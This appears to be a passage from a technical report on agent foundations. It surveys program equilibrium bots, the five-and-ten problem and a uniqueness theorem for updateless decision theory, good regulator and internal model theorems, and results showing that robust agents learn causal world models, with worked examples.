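Programs can also achieve this cooperation without relying on Löb's theorem. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* explains an alternative suggested by Andrew Critch, based on a result called Payor's lemma. Here a program cooperates if, roughly, its opponent would cooperate assuming that the program itself does. So we can't tell from the fact that such programs cooperate which of the two conditions they are checking.

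FairBot cooperates with *CooperateBot*, a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste, because CooperateBot would cooperate anyway. Their *PrudentBot* cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against *DefectBot*, which always defects. The second check needs the stronger system because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if PA doesn't prove that DefectBot cooperates, and showing that no such proof exists requires the assumption that PA is consistent.

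| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

PrudentBot does better than FairBot against these four opponents, but it isn't optimal in general. No program gets the best possible result against every opponent, because for each program, some opponent cooperates with every program except that one. Barasz and colleagues restrict the class to *modal agents*, whose choices depend only on what is provable about how the opponent acts towards them and towards certain simpler modal agents. Even within this class, if two agents ever act differently, some third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. For instance, *TrollBot* cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot.

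Limited reasoning power is also an obstacle. *WaitFairBot* is a variant of FairBot whose cooperation can be proved only with strong consistency axioms. Every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with some version of WaitFairBot. Barasz and colleagues don't expect TrollBots to come up in practice and think PrudentBot may be good enough against the opponents that do, but they leave open how to make this precise.

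A modal agent that provably cooperates with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot, as PrudentBot does, can't base its choice only on whether the opponent provably cooperates with it. CooperateBot provably cooperates with everyone, and FairBot provably cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with it, so an agent that checked nothing else would treat the two alike. The agent must therefore also take into account how its opponent acts towards some third program, as PrudentBot does with DefectBot.

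Like the theorem about sorting, this conclusion depends on restricting the form of the program. A program that isn't a modal agent doesn't need the third party, because it can store a copy of FairBot's source code, cooperate with an opponent whose code matches the copy, and defect against every other opponent.

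## A uniqueness theorem for updateless decision theory

Modal UDT acts optimally in any provably fair problem if it has the right axiom, but so do programs that work quite differently. Conversely, the uniqueness theorem shows that an agent that does as well as possible in a class of very simple environments follows a version of UDT. This version includes the odd rule that if the agent can prove it won't take some action, it takes that action. The rule prevents a mistake that proof-searching agents can make even when choosing between two banknotes.

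### The five-and-ten problem

Löb's theorem can lead a program to take a $5 bill instead of a $10 bill if it acts on a proof of one particular sentence. An agent that compares the payoffs of the two bills can make the same mistake. For each bill, it asks an oracle whether PA proves "if I take this bill, I get $0", then asks the same about $5 and $10, and records the first payoff that gets a yes. It then takes the bill with the higher recorded payoff, or the $5 bill if the two are equal.

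PA does prove that taking the $10 yields $10. But if it also proves that the agent won't take the $10, it proves "if I take the $10, I get nothing", since the "if" part is false.

Suppose PA proves that the agent won't take the $10. The agent writes $0 for the $10 bill and at least $0 for the $5 bill, so it takes the $5. PA can verify this reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves that the agent won't take the $10, the agent won't take it". By Löb's theorem, PA does prove that the agent won't take the $10, so the agent takes the $5.

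This argument doesn't depend on the value of the $10 bill, so the agent would still take the $5 bill if the $10 bill were worth a million dollars. By the same argument with the bills swapped, an agent that breaks ties in favour of the $10 bill always takes it, even if the other bill is worth more.

*UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) traces the mistake to the agent's knowledge of the order in which it would find proofs. Changing the order doesn't reliably help. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that an agent that tries short proofs first will take the $10 here. But if we replace the environment with an equivalent program that is harder to predict, the shortest proof may be one of the misleading ones.

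Making the agent uncertain about its own actions doesn't reliably help either. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always turns left and thinks it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly, whatever is on the right, because it would then be insane. Forcing the agent to try each action at random only teaches it what happens when it acts unpredictably. For example, an applicant for a security guard job might get away with one random theft, but an interviewer who can read the applicant's source code would never hire a habitual thief.

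### Acting against the proof

Vladimir Nesov suggested a different remedy, which *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) turns into an algorithm:

1. If PA proves that you won't take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, find a payoff for each action that PA proves the action leads to.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Slepnev calls the first step playing chicken with the universe. If PA proved that the agent won't take the $10, the agent would take it, and PA would have proved something false. Since PA proves only truths, no such proof exists, and neither do the misleading proofs that would depend on it. The agent therefore never has to carry out the rule, but the argument requires that it would if PA had such a proof.

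The same algorithm takes one box in Newcomb's problem. From the environment's code alone, PA proves that taking one box yields $1 million and taking both yields $1,000. If PA also proved that taking one box yields $42, it would prove that the agent doesn't take one box. Step 1 would then make the agent take one box, so PA would have proved something false.

Benson-Tilsen isn't fully satisfied with the rule, because the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. So it matters whether an agent could be optimal without the rule.

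### Assumptions and conclusion

Benson-Tilsen's paper answers this for agents that go through possible payoffs in a fixed order, like the one that took the $5. Such an agent is sure to get the best payoff only if it starts with the highest possible payoff, or with an imaginary one above all the others. This has the same effect as step 1, because an action that the agent provably won't take gets the top score, and the agent would then take an action with that score. The uniqueness theorem, which the same author published afterwards, also covers agents that don't search in a fixed order. Its assumptions are:

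- There are finitely many actions, and a payoff can be any whole number.
- The agent learns about its environment only by asking the oracle whether PA proves "if I take this action, I get this payoff".
- The agent eventually chooses an action for every possible pattern of answers, including patterns that it will never receive.
- The environment is *transparent*, meaning that for every action, PA proves at least one statement of this form.

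For each action, the oracle then answers yes either to exactly one payoff (a *single yes*) or to every payoff (a *blanket yes*). If it answers yes to two different payoffs, PA has proved that the agent won't take the action, so the oracle answers yes to every payoff.

A *simple* environment is a table that lists a payoff for each action. By the theorem, an agent that is optimal in every simple environment must check the actions one after another, take any that it provably won't take, and otherwise take the action with the best provable payoff.

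### The proof

Two bills allow four patterns of answers. The table shows what the agent from the five-and-ten problem does in each case, and what an agent following Slepnev's algorithm does if it checks the $5 bill first.

| Answers about the $5 | Answers about the $10 | Agent without the rule | Agent with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket yes | Blanket yes | Takes $5 | Takes $5 |
| Single yes | Blanket yes | Takes $5 | Takes $10 |
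| Blanket yes | Single yes | Takes $10 | Takes $5 |
| Single yes | Single yes | Takes $10 | Takes $10 |

We can predict an agent's real action from its column. We start with a blanket yes for every action and see which action the agent takes. We then change the answer for that action to a single yes for its true payoff, and see which action the agent takes now. We repeat this until the agent takes some action a second time, and that is its real action. The agent without the rule takes $5 in the first row and $5 again in the second, so the prediction is $5. The agent with the rule takes $5, then $10, then $10 again in the last row, so the prediction is $10.

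If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the oracle would give a blanket yes for every action and the agent would take the first action in the sequence. Therefore, if PA proved that the agent won't take that action, it would also prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed it can't do. So the oracle must give a single yes for the first action. A similar argument, one level deeper, applies to each later action up to the repetition.

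Löb's theorem rules out the actions that the sequence hasn't reached. If PA proves that the agent won't take any of them, the oracle answers yes to every question about them, and the agent then chooses among the actions already reached. So a proof that the agent avoids the unreached actions would make it avoid them, and by Löb's theorem PA has such a proof.

Suppose the sequence stops before it reaches some action. The prediction didn't use that action's payoff, so we can raise that payoff above all the others without changing the prediction. The new environment is just as simple, but the agent misses the best action. An optimal agent's sequence must therefore reach every action, and it reaches a new action only when the agent takes that action despite a blanket yes. Once the oracle has given a single yes for every action, the agent must take the best one.

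This argument works only if payoffs have no upper limit. If no action could pay more than $10, an agent that had found one worth $10 could safely ignore the other actions.

### How much the theorem fixes

The theorem allows different orders of checking, and the order can depend on what the agent has found so far. With three actions, an agent might start with the first, then check the second if the first action's payoff is even, or the third if that payoff is odd.

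The source code can vary too. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a version of UDT that has no separate step for taking actions it provably doesn't take. Like modal UDT, it first looks for proofs that some action leads to the best outcome. If PA proved that the agent wouldn't take some action, PA would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome, so the agent would still take an action that it provably doesn't take. According to a comment under *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, Fallenstein verified that the result should hold for both versions.

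The proof also places no condition on the third row of the table, which neither agent's sequence visits. An agent that took the $10 there would ignore a proof that it won't take the $5, but would still be optimal in every simple environment with two actions. So the conclusion is a little too strong if we read it as requiring the agent to act against every such proof.

If there were only finitely many possible payoffs, the agent could store all its responses in a lookup table with one row for each pattern of answers. An optimal agent in a simple environment always gets exactly one yes for each action, so the rows for other patterns describe what it would do with answers it never gets. These responses matter only because proofs in PA can refer to them.

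The theorem does have some consequences for what the program does. If the last action in the sequence isn't the best one, the program must ask at least one question about that action that gets a no. Otherwise it couldn't distinguish the case where only one question about the action gets a yes from the case where all of them do, and in the second case it would take the action.

But the theorem assumes that the agent evaluates the consequences of its own actions. Benson-Tilsen remarks that it could evaluate other programs instead. A simple environment treats all programs alike, so the agent could compare what it would get if it were replaced by a program that always takes the $10 or by one that always takes the $5. This gives the correct payoffs, and the agent can choose the better one without any rule about its own inaction. Benson-Tilsen prefers that the agent evaluate its own actions because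 this is closer to the reasoning of an agent that can recognise its own copies. That is a reason to build such an agent for Newcomb's problem, but simple environments contain no copies, so an agent can do well in them without reasoning this way.

So the agent is a version of UDT mostly because of the oracle and the questions the agent may ask. Optimality determines the rule, and only for agents limited to those questions.

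The oracle is also uncomputable, so the theorem doesn't cover any program a computer could run. The five-and-ten problem doesn't need an oracle, though. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that searches for proofs for a limited time and takes the $5 if that time is long enough. The theorem also doesn't rule out an agent that is optimal without the rule but would run forever on some answers it never gets.

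### Beyond simple environments

The rule can itself cause a mistake in an environment that depends on why the agent acts. *Troll Bridge*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, describes a bridge guarded by a troll. Crossing is worth 10 and staying away is worth 0, but if PA is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge and crossing is worth −10. Since PA is consistent, a program that always crosses gets 10.

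Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10. An agent that follows Slepnev's algorithm would cross only if PA also proved that the agent won't cross, or that crossing yields something better. Either way, PA would be inconsistent, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if PA proves that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent does not cross.

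An agent that needs proof can reasonably avoid a bridge it can't prove safe. But a similar argument also keeps an agent that uses probabilities from crossing, if it has a rule to take any action to which it gives probability zero. If the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses because of this rule, the agent becomes certain that crossing will go badly. It stays away even if the payoff is −0.000001 for an explosion and 10 for a safe crossing. Dropping the rule would bring back the five-and-ten problem, which *Troll Bridge* describes as much more common.

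The rule also protects only the agent that follows it. Soares and Fallenstein consider using proof-based UDT to find the best action for a program that always chooses "Low". PA proves that the program won't choose "Medium", so it also proves that choosing "Medium" would lead to the best outcome. UDT may then recommend "Medium" even if "High" would lead to a better outcome.

The transparency assumption can fail when there are several such agents. To prove what its action leads to, each agent may need to prove what the other will do, which depends on the answers the other gets from its oracle. Neither can prove that PA is consistent, so neither can rule out that the other's oracle answers yes to every question. They may therefore be unable to prove any consequences of their actions. A commenter under *A simple approach to 5-and-10* concludes that "Modal UDT is single player only". Slepnev's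 algorithm handles a prisoner's dilemma between identical agents with identical payoffs, but the discussion under his post lists games with unequal payoffs as unsolved.

Programs that try to answer other questions can do better. Barasz and colleagues' FairBot checks only whether its opponent cooperates, so it doesn't have to work out the consequences of its own action. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes software that automatically writes computer-checked proofs of cooperation for pairs of programs of this general type. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) use probabilities instead of proofs. They predict their own future actions as well as their future observations, and treat their own actions as evidence about what similar agents will do. If their prior gives the truth some weight, they can predict one another consistently.

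## Must a good controller contain a model of what it controls

Unlike the theorems about UDT, control theory deals with agents that people actually build, such as thermostats and autopilots. A slogan often quoted about them is the title of a paper in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things: *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). Conant and Ashby proved a theorem much weaker than their conclusion that a brain that keeps its owner alive must learn by forming models of its environment.

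### What Conant and Ashby proved

The system is in some state s, and each state has a fixed probability. The regulator responds with an action r, possibly at random, and s and r together determine an outcome z. An optimal regulator minimizes the *entropy* of the outcome. Entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), measures in bits how unpredictable the outcome is. It is 0 if the outcome is always the same and 1 for a fair coin toss.

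Suppose the weather pushes a greenhouse 5 degrees below its usual temperature, leaves it alone, or pushes it 5 degrees above, with equal probability. The regulator can add −5, 0 or 5 degrees. If it always adds 0, the temperature has three equally likely values and an entropy of about 1.58 bits. If it instead cancels each push, the temperature never changes and the entropy is 0.

The proof has two steps:

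1. Suppose that in some state a regulator randomises between two actions that lead to different outcomes. Shift some probability towards the action whose outcome is more common overall. The distribution of outcomes becomes more uneven, which lowers its entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal.
2. An optimal regulator therefore randomises only between actions that lead to the same outcome. It could always take one of them without changing any outcome, and its action would then be a function of the state.

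Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulators act as a deterministic function of the system's state. They call this function a model, and they call a regulator "unnecessarily complex" if its actions include randomness that serves no purpose.

This sense of "model" is very undemanding. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator that merely copies the state to its output would qualify. A regulator that ignores the state would also qualify. A commenter under the same post imagines streets that tend to fill with rubbish. Suppose a cleaning crew would succeed on half of all days, and the regulator knows which days. If it sends the crew on those days, the streets are clean half the time and the entropy is 1 bit. If it never sends the crew, the streets are always full of rubbish and the entropy is 0. The optimal regulator can therefore be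 a constant function that produces terrible results.

We can choose what z stands for so that low entropy and high utility roughly coincide, by attaching more random coin flips to worse outcomes. But this doesn't help with the constant function, which is also the best policy whenever one fixed action always achieves the goal.

### Acting on partial information

Conant and Ashby's proof also assumes that the regulator observes the exact state, so it never has to infer anything. Wentworth instead gives the regulator an observation x that may reveal only part of the state, and judges it by expected utility. The best action then depends on x only through the posterior, the probabilities of the states given x. If two observations lead to the same posterior, the same actions are optimal for both, so responding differently would add needless complexity. The simplest optimal regulator therefore acts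 as if it computed the posterior and chose an action from that alone.

Wentworth wasn't sure that this also holds for entropy, because the best response to one observation can then depend on the responses to others. Suppose the regulator can make the outcome 0 or 1 after one observation, but only 1 after another. Either choice makes the outcome predictable after the first observation, but the regulator must choose 1 to make it predictable across both observations.

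Alfred Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, showed that the result does hold. The proof considers a regulator that, after observation x, takes action a with probability q and action b otherwise, while its responses to all other observations stay fixed. The overall distribution of outcomes is then a mixture of the distributions produced by always taking a after x and always taking b. Entropy is concave, so if these two distributions differ, the mixture has more entropy than at least one of them, and the regulator would do better to always take the corresponding action. If they are the same, randomising makes no difference. The same argument applies to two observations with the same posterior, since responding to them differently amounts to randomising. Harwood's proof also allows the outcome to depend partly on chance.

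Harwood stresses that all these versions describe the relationship between inputs and outputs and do not determine the regulator's internal structure. In this report's terms, they are as-if results.

### Limited memory and a task revealed later

Wentworth splits the regulator's information into two parts to draw a conclusion about its internals. The regulator first observes x and stores a summary M. It then receives a second input y, which specifies its task, and must choose an action using only M and y.

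For example, an agent looks at the sky in the evening. After dark, someone offers it a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow. The price is sometimes 50 cents and sometimes 75 cents.

| Evening sky | Probability of rain | Ticket at 50 cents | Ticket at 75 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.2 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Hazy | 0.2 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Cloudy | 0.6 | Buy | Refuse |
| Black | 0.9 | Buy | Buy |

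If the price were always 50 cents, the agent would only have to remember whether rain is more likely than not. With both prices possible, it must also distinguish a cloudy sky from a black one. It never has to distinguish a clear sky from a hazy one, so if it stores as little as possible, its memory has exactly three states, one for each posterior.

The general proof applies the same argument in two directions. If two observations lead to different posteriors, and at least one possible task has different best actions under those posteriors, an optimal agent must store different summaries. If the posteriors are the same, the agent never needs to tell the observations apart, so an optimal agent with minimal memory stores the same summary for both. The summary M therefore corresponds one-to-one with the posterior.

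This is a fairly strong result about memory, but the agent could store the letters A, B and C without ever storing or calculating the numbers 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. It could use one table to turn skies into letters and another to turn letters and prices into decisions.

The theorem also needs the premise of minimal memory, because an agent with memory to spare could simply remember the sky. Some commenters apply the theorem to neural networks, with the training data as x, the weights as M, and a new input as y. One of them concludes that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build internal models of their environments, but admits that the tasks may not be varied enough to make every difference between posteriors matter. Networks may also fail to meet the minimal-memory premise, since a network with spare capacity can keep more than it needs. Theorems about belief states address the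 related case of an agent that observes and acts many times.

### The internal model principle

A commenter under Harwood's post objected that a room thermostat regulates temperature without modelling anything. The good regulator theorem doesn't cover thermostats, because its regulator receives no feedback about the outcome and its setting doesn't include time. A separate result, the internal model principle, applies to devices that correct errors by feedback. Francis and Wonham (1976) established it for linear systems in *The internal model principle of control theory*.

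Let x be the difference between a room's temperature and the target, u the effect of the heating or cooling, and d a disturbance such as sunshine. The rate of change of x is

x′ = −x + u + d.

A simple controller sets u = −9x. If d = 1, then x′ = −10x + 1, and the temperature settles where this is zero, at an error of 0.1. In general, u = −kx leaves an error of d/(1 + k), which shrinks as k grows, but no finite k removes it. If x reached zero, u would also be zero, and the disturbance would move the temperature away again.

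The controller can also accumulate past errors in a quantity z, with z′ = 9x and u = −9x − z. Engineers call this part an *integrator*. Both x and z stop changing only when x = 0 and z = d. If everything starts at zero and d = 1, the error rises to about 0.084 and then fades, falling below 0.001 within five units of time. The same controller removes the error for every constant d, even if the heater is stronger or weaker than expected.

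The controller needs an integrator because it must succeed across a class of environments. If d were always 1 and the heater always ran at its expected strength, a controller with a fixed offset, u = −9x − 1, would also remove the error. But if the heater ran at 90% of that strength, an error of about 0.011 would remain, and any other value of d would cause an error even with the heater at its expected strength.

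Once the error x is zero, the controller has zero input, but it must keep producing −d to cancel the disturbance d. Its internal state must therefore be able to generate every disturbance in the class without further input. An integrator can do this for constant disturbances, which satisfy d′ = 0, because its state z also satisfies z′ = 0 when x = 0. If d is sin t instead, the integrator leaves an error that oscillates between about −0.08 and 0.08. To remove that error, the controller needs an oscillator of the same frequency.

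Bin, Huang and colleagues (2021) state the general result in *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*. If a controller removes the error even when the parameters of the controlled system change, it must use feedback from the regulated quantity, and its feedback loop must reproduce the dynamics of the disturbances and target signals. This constrains the controller's internals more than the good regulator theorem does, because it restricts how the controller's state changes. But the required model is of the disturbances and target signals, and nothing in the integrator represents how fast the room loses heat or how strong the heater is.

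The program can still vary. It could keep a list of past errors and add them up whenever it needs u, without storing z. An observer could calculate z from the list, so the program would still contain the dynamics, though not in any single component.

Conant and Ashby considered control by error inferior because an error must occur before the controller can respond. They preferred regulators that detect the cause of an error. For example, a cow in a stream of icy air senses the cold at its skin and can warm its blood before its blood temperature falls. The integrator removes the lasting error, but it still has this limitation because the error must rise before it fades.

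Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, extends the principle to systems that move in steps between finitely many states. He assumes that the whole system settles, with no error, into a pattern that the outside world determines, and that the controller then changes without outside input. Under these assumptions, the controller contains a faithful copy of the outside world's dynamics if its states reveal enough about that world. Wonham then derives the assumption that the controller needs no outside input from the requirement of robustness, provided that the parameters can vary widely enough.

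Real controllers often violate these assumptions. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out that a controller that holds a noisy system within a margin of its target must keep reacting to the noise, so it never runs independently. They also find it hard to justify the assumption that, once the system has settled, each state of the outside world goes with exactly one state of the whole system. Without that assumption, they can still show that the controller models the whole system, including itself, in the sense that the system's states can be mapped onto the controller's so that the two change in step. This map is part of an outside observer's description and need not be a mechanism in the controller.

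### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Baltieri and colleagues show that such a map also lets an observer interpret the controller's state as a belief about which system states are possible, without probabilities. The possible states are those that correspond to the controller's state. As the controller's state changes, the belief changes consistently with Bayesian reasoning about what is possible. However, the controller makes no real use of observations, because it runs independently once the error is gone.

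Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, extend this interpretation to every successful regulator in a deterministic setting, including those that keep reacting. They call an agent a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable combined states of agent and environment that the pair never leaves once inside. An observer can then interpret each internal state of the agent as the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in this set.

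Even the thermostat has beliefs in this sense. Suppose the temperature rises by one degree per step when the heater is on and falls by one degree when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater on at 20 degrees or below, switches it off at 22 or above, and leaves it as it is in between. The temperature then cycles between 20 and 22. The heater is on at 20 and as the temperature rises through 21, and off at 22 and as the temperature falls through 21. So the observer can interpret "on" as the belief that it is 20 or 21 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is 21 or 22.

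These beliefs change sensibly. If the belief is "20 or 21", one step of heating should bring the temperature to 21 or 22. If the thermometer then reads 22, the heater switches off, and the new belief includes 22. If it reads 21, the heater stays on, and the belief is again "20 or 21". A perfect reasoner would now be sure the temperature is 21, but Virgo and colleagues allow the agent to forget information.

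The beliefs depend partly on the observer's choices. If 19 degrees is also acceptable, a second observer could include the case where the temperature starts at 19 with the heater on. The state "on" would then mean "19, 20 or 21", although the thermostat is the same.

Virgo and colleagues' theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has one state and therefore one unchanging belief. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs would change with each clue. The theorem doesn't distinguish between them, so "every good regulator has a model" is true in their sense partly because the model can be trivial. They reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer must start by building a model.

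### How many bits an optimal policy reveals

Another approach measures how much information an agent's behaviour contains about its environment. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an environment with n states and m actions. The agent always knows the current state, and its policy assigns one action to each state. Rewards depend only on the state, and at least two states have different rewards.

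Harwood and colleagues consider an observer who starts with a uniform prior over all possible transition probabilities, then learns which policy is optimal. They prove that this reduces the observer's uncertainty about the environment by exactly n log₂ m bits on average, which is the *mutual information* between the environment and the optimal policy. The number is the same whichever states are rewarding, and for discounted rewards, average rewards and total rewards over a fixed time, apart from a small proviso for tasks that last one step.

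There are mⁿ possible policies. For any two of them, swapping the effects of the actions on which they disagree turns an environment where one is optimal into an environment where the other is. The swap preserves volume and ties have probability zero, so each policy is optimal in a fraction 1/mⁿ of the environments. Learning the optimal policy therefore gives log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

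With two states, good and bad, and two actions, an optimal policy gives 2 bits of information about the environment. The optimal action in each state is the one more likely to lead to the good state, so the policy shows which action has the higher probability, but not whether the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.50 or 1 and 0. With ten states and four actions, the policy gives 20 bits about an environment that takes 360 independent probabilities to describe.

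The result depends on the prior, but any prior that treats the actions symmetrically gives the same number. If the observer already knew that the first action was best in every state, they would learn nothing from seeing the policy.

For an environment with n states and m actions, Harwood and colleagues describe n log₂ m bits as a lower bound on the "implicit world model" that optimal behaviour requires, but they say the result "makes no claims about the form or implementation" of such a model. n log₂ m bits is just enough to write down the policy as a lookup table with one action for each state. The behaviour of an agent that can pursue many different goals reveals more, and if the goals are suitable, an observer can recover the environment's transition probabilities from it.

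## Adapting to changed environments and learning causal structure

An observer who changes the environment and sees how the agent responds can learn much more about that environment than a single optimal policy reveals. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that if an agent does well under a large enough family of changes, an observer can work out from its choices which variables in the environment cause which, and with what probabilities. They describe this as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem.

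### Causes and interventions

Suppose a commuter decides every morning, before seeing the road, whether to drive or take the train. Driving is worth 10 if the road is clear and 0 if it is jammed. The train is always worth 6. Police are on the road on 20% of mornings. The road is jammed on 70% of mornings with police and 10% of mornings without, or 22% of mornings overall.

Police checks might slow the traffic, or jams might attract the police. A *causal Bayesian network* records which of these is true. It has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects, with no loops, and gives the probabilities of each variable's values for every combination of its direct causes' values. If police cause jams, the arrow runs from police to jam and the probabilities are those above. If jams attract police, the arrow runs the other way, jams happen on 22% of mornings, and police turn up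 on about 64% of jammed mornings and 8% of clear ones. Both networks predict the same frequency for every combination of police and jam, so a record of ordinary mornings can't distinguish them.

An *intervention* changes how a variable gets its value and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Suppose the police chief starts sending officers to the road every morning. If police cause jams, the chance of a jam rises to 70%, driving is worth only 3, and the commuter should take the train. If jams attract police, the chance of a jam stays at 22%, and the commuter should drive, which is worth 7.8.

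By Richens and Everitt's reasoning, no machine learning method trained only on data from ordinary mornings can guarantee a good choice after the chief's order unless it makes further assumptions. Learning to cope with the change includes learning which way the arrow points.

### The theorem

The agent makes one decision, possibly after observing some of the variables. The decision must not affect any variable the payoff depends on. The commuter meets this condition if one more car doesn't cause a jam. There must also be two probability distributions over the variables such that no single policy is best for both. If the train were worth 11, the commuter would always take it, and an observer would learn nothing about the traffic.

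The environment changes through *local interventions*, which replace a variable's value with a function of the value it would otherwise have had. For example, an intervention can fix the value, reverse a yes or no, or move an object a metre to the left. The family also includes every *mixture* of local interventions, in which one intervention is drawn at random with stated probabilities. The agent is told the mixture, but not which intervention was drawn.

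Richens and Everitt prove three results:

- If the agent chooses optimally under every mixture, an observer who knows the payoffs and the list of variables can recover the arrows and probabilities for all variables that directly or indirectly affect the payoff. This includes variables that matter only because they affect what the agent observes.
- If the agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture, the observer can recover approximate probabilities. For small δ, the largest possible error grows in proportion to δ. The observer may miss arrows with weak effects but won't add false ones.
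- Conversely, anyone who has the causal network can compute an optimal policy for every such change, and for any other payoff that depends on the same variables. If the probabilities in the network are slightly wrong, the regret is at most proportional to the error.

The first two results hold for "almost all" environments, meaning that the exceptions would have probability zero if we drew the probabilities and payoffs from a smooth distribution. An exception would be an environment where roadworks make journey times more variable without changing the average, and a commuter cares only about the average. The commuter would never respond to roadworks, so the commuter's choices couldn't reveal how roadworks affect journey times.

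### How the proof works

Suppose police do cause jams, but the observer doesn't know this. The observer wants to find the probability of a jam when police are present, which is 0.7.

1. The observer asks what the commuter would do if police were always present. The answer is to take the train.
2. The observer finds another intervention that makes driving better, such as keeping the road clear by force.
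3. The observer mixes the two. With probability q there are police on the road and traffic takes its course, and otherwise the road is clear. The chance of a jam is now 0.7q.
4. The observer varies q. The commuter drives when q is small and takes the train when q is large, switching at q = 4/7.
5. At the switch, both actions must be equally good. Driving is worth as much as the train when the chance of a jam is 0.4, so the unknown probability is 0.4 ÷ 4/7 = 0.7.

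To find the probability p of a jam without police, the observer mixes "police never present", with weight q, and a guaranteed jam, since the commuter would otherwise always drive. The commuter switches at q = 2/3. The chance of a jam is 1 − q(1 − p), and setting this to 0.4 gives p = 0.1. The probability of a jam is therefore 0.7 with police and 0.1 without, so there is an arrow from police to jam, and there is no arrow back because the network has no loops.

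The observer can then work out how often police are present. The same method, without any intervention on the police, gives an overall jam probability of 0.22. If police are present with probability s, then 0.7s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.22, so s = 0.2. The observer learns this from the commuter's choices, even though the commuter cares only about jams. In larger networks, the proof works backwards from the payoff in the same way, using the probabilities already found to solve for the next ones.

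Suppose the commuter's regret can be as high as 0.5. From a switch, the observer can then infer only that the chance of a jam is between 0.35 and 0.45. If the commuter still switches at 4/7 and 2/3, the probability of a jam is between 0.61 and 0.79 with police, and between 0.03 and 0.18 without. These ranges don't overlap, so the observer can still be sure of the arrow. Halving the permitted regret halves the width of both ranges.

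But the factor multiplying δ can be very large. To find s, the observer divided by 0.6, the difference between the two jam probabilities. If police raised the chance of a jam only from 0.10 to 0.11, the observer would divide by 0.01, and an error of 0.01 in the overall jam probability could shift the estimate of s from 0 to 1.

*Proof Explained for Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post from an agent-foundations fellowship, argues that the approximate result also depends on three unstated assumptions. The agent must not randomise, its regret must be small after every possible observation, not just on average, and the points at which it switches actions must be slightly shifted versions of the optimal ones. The commuter example doesn't need the last assumption, because with two actions any switch puts the chance of a jam between 0.35 and 0.45.

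### Simulations

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two possible actions and two hidden yes-or-no variables, joined by a causal arrow in a random direction. The probabilities and payoffs were also random. The simulated agent computed the best action after each intervention, but chose at random between the two actions whenever the worse one was also within its regret bound. The recovery algorithm's only inputs were these choices and the payoffs.

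The algorithm still found the correct causal structure in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing the arrow's direction, when the regret bound was 30% of the difference in expected payoff between the two actions before any intervention. The errors seemed to grow less than proportionally with the regret.

So an observer can recover causal structure from an agent that is far from optimal, at least in tiny environments. But the simulated agent computed its choices from the true probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show that trained systems meet such a regret bound.

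### How many changes must the agent handle?

The family of changes is very large. Richens and Everitt note that mixing interventions that fix every variable can produce any probability distribution over the variables. An agent needs no causal knowledge to handle these mixtures, because their descriptions already contain all the probabilities. The agent must also do well under the informative mixtures, which leave part of the network to run as usual, and it must do well even if some of its usual observations are missing.

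In Richens and Everitt's example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor must make good decisions immediately, without trial and error. Richens and Everitt conclude that the doctor must have a good approximation of how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect each other. However, the theorem requires the ability to handle every possible intervention on every variable, and a competent doctor may handle many treatments without being able to do that.

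An observer learns less from a smaller family of environments. If the commuter can respond only to "police always" and "police never", the observer sees them take the train in the first case and the car in the second. This shows only that police make jams more likely, and that the probabilities of a jam with and without police lie on opposite sides of 0.4. Richens and Everitt expect, but don't prove, that observers can generally recover some causal knowledge from smaller families.

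The assumption that the observer knows the payoffs matters less here than for Savage, whose probabilities depended on a convention about utility. In this example, all the observer needs to know about the payoffs is that the commuter switches at a 40% chance of a jam, which the observer could discover by mixing a guaranteed jam with a guaranteed clear road.

### Actions that change the environment

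The condition that decisions don't affect the relevant variables suits prediction tasks, but it excludes most control problems, including the thermostat. Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop this condition. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, and to some problems with several agents or a sequence of decisions.

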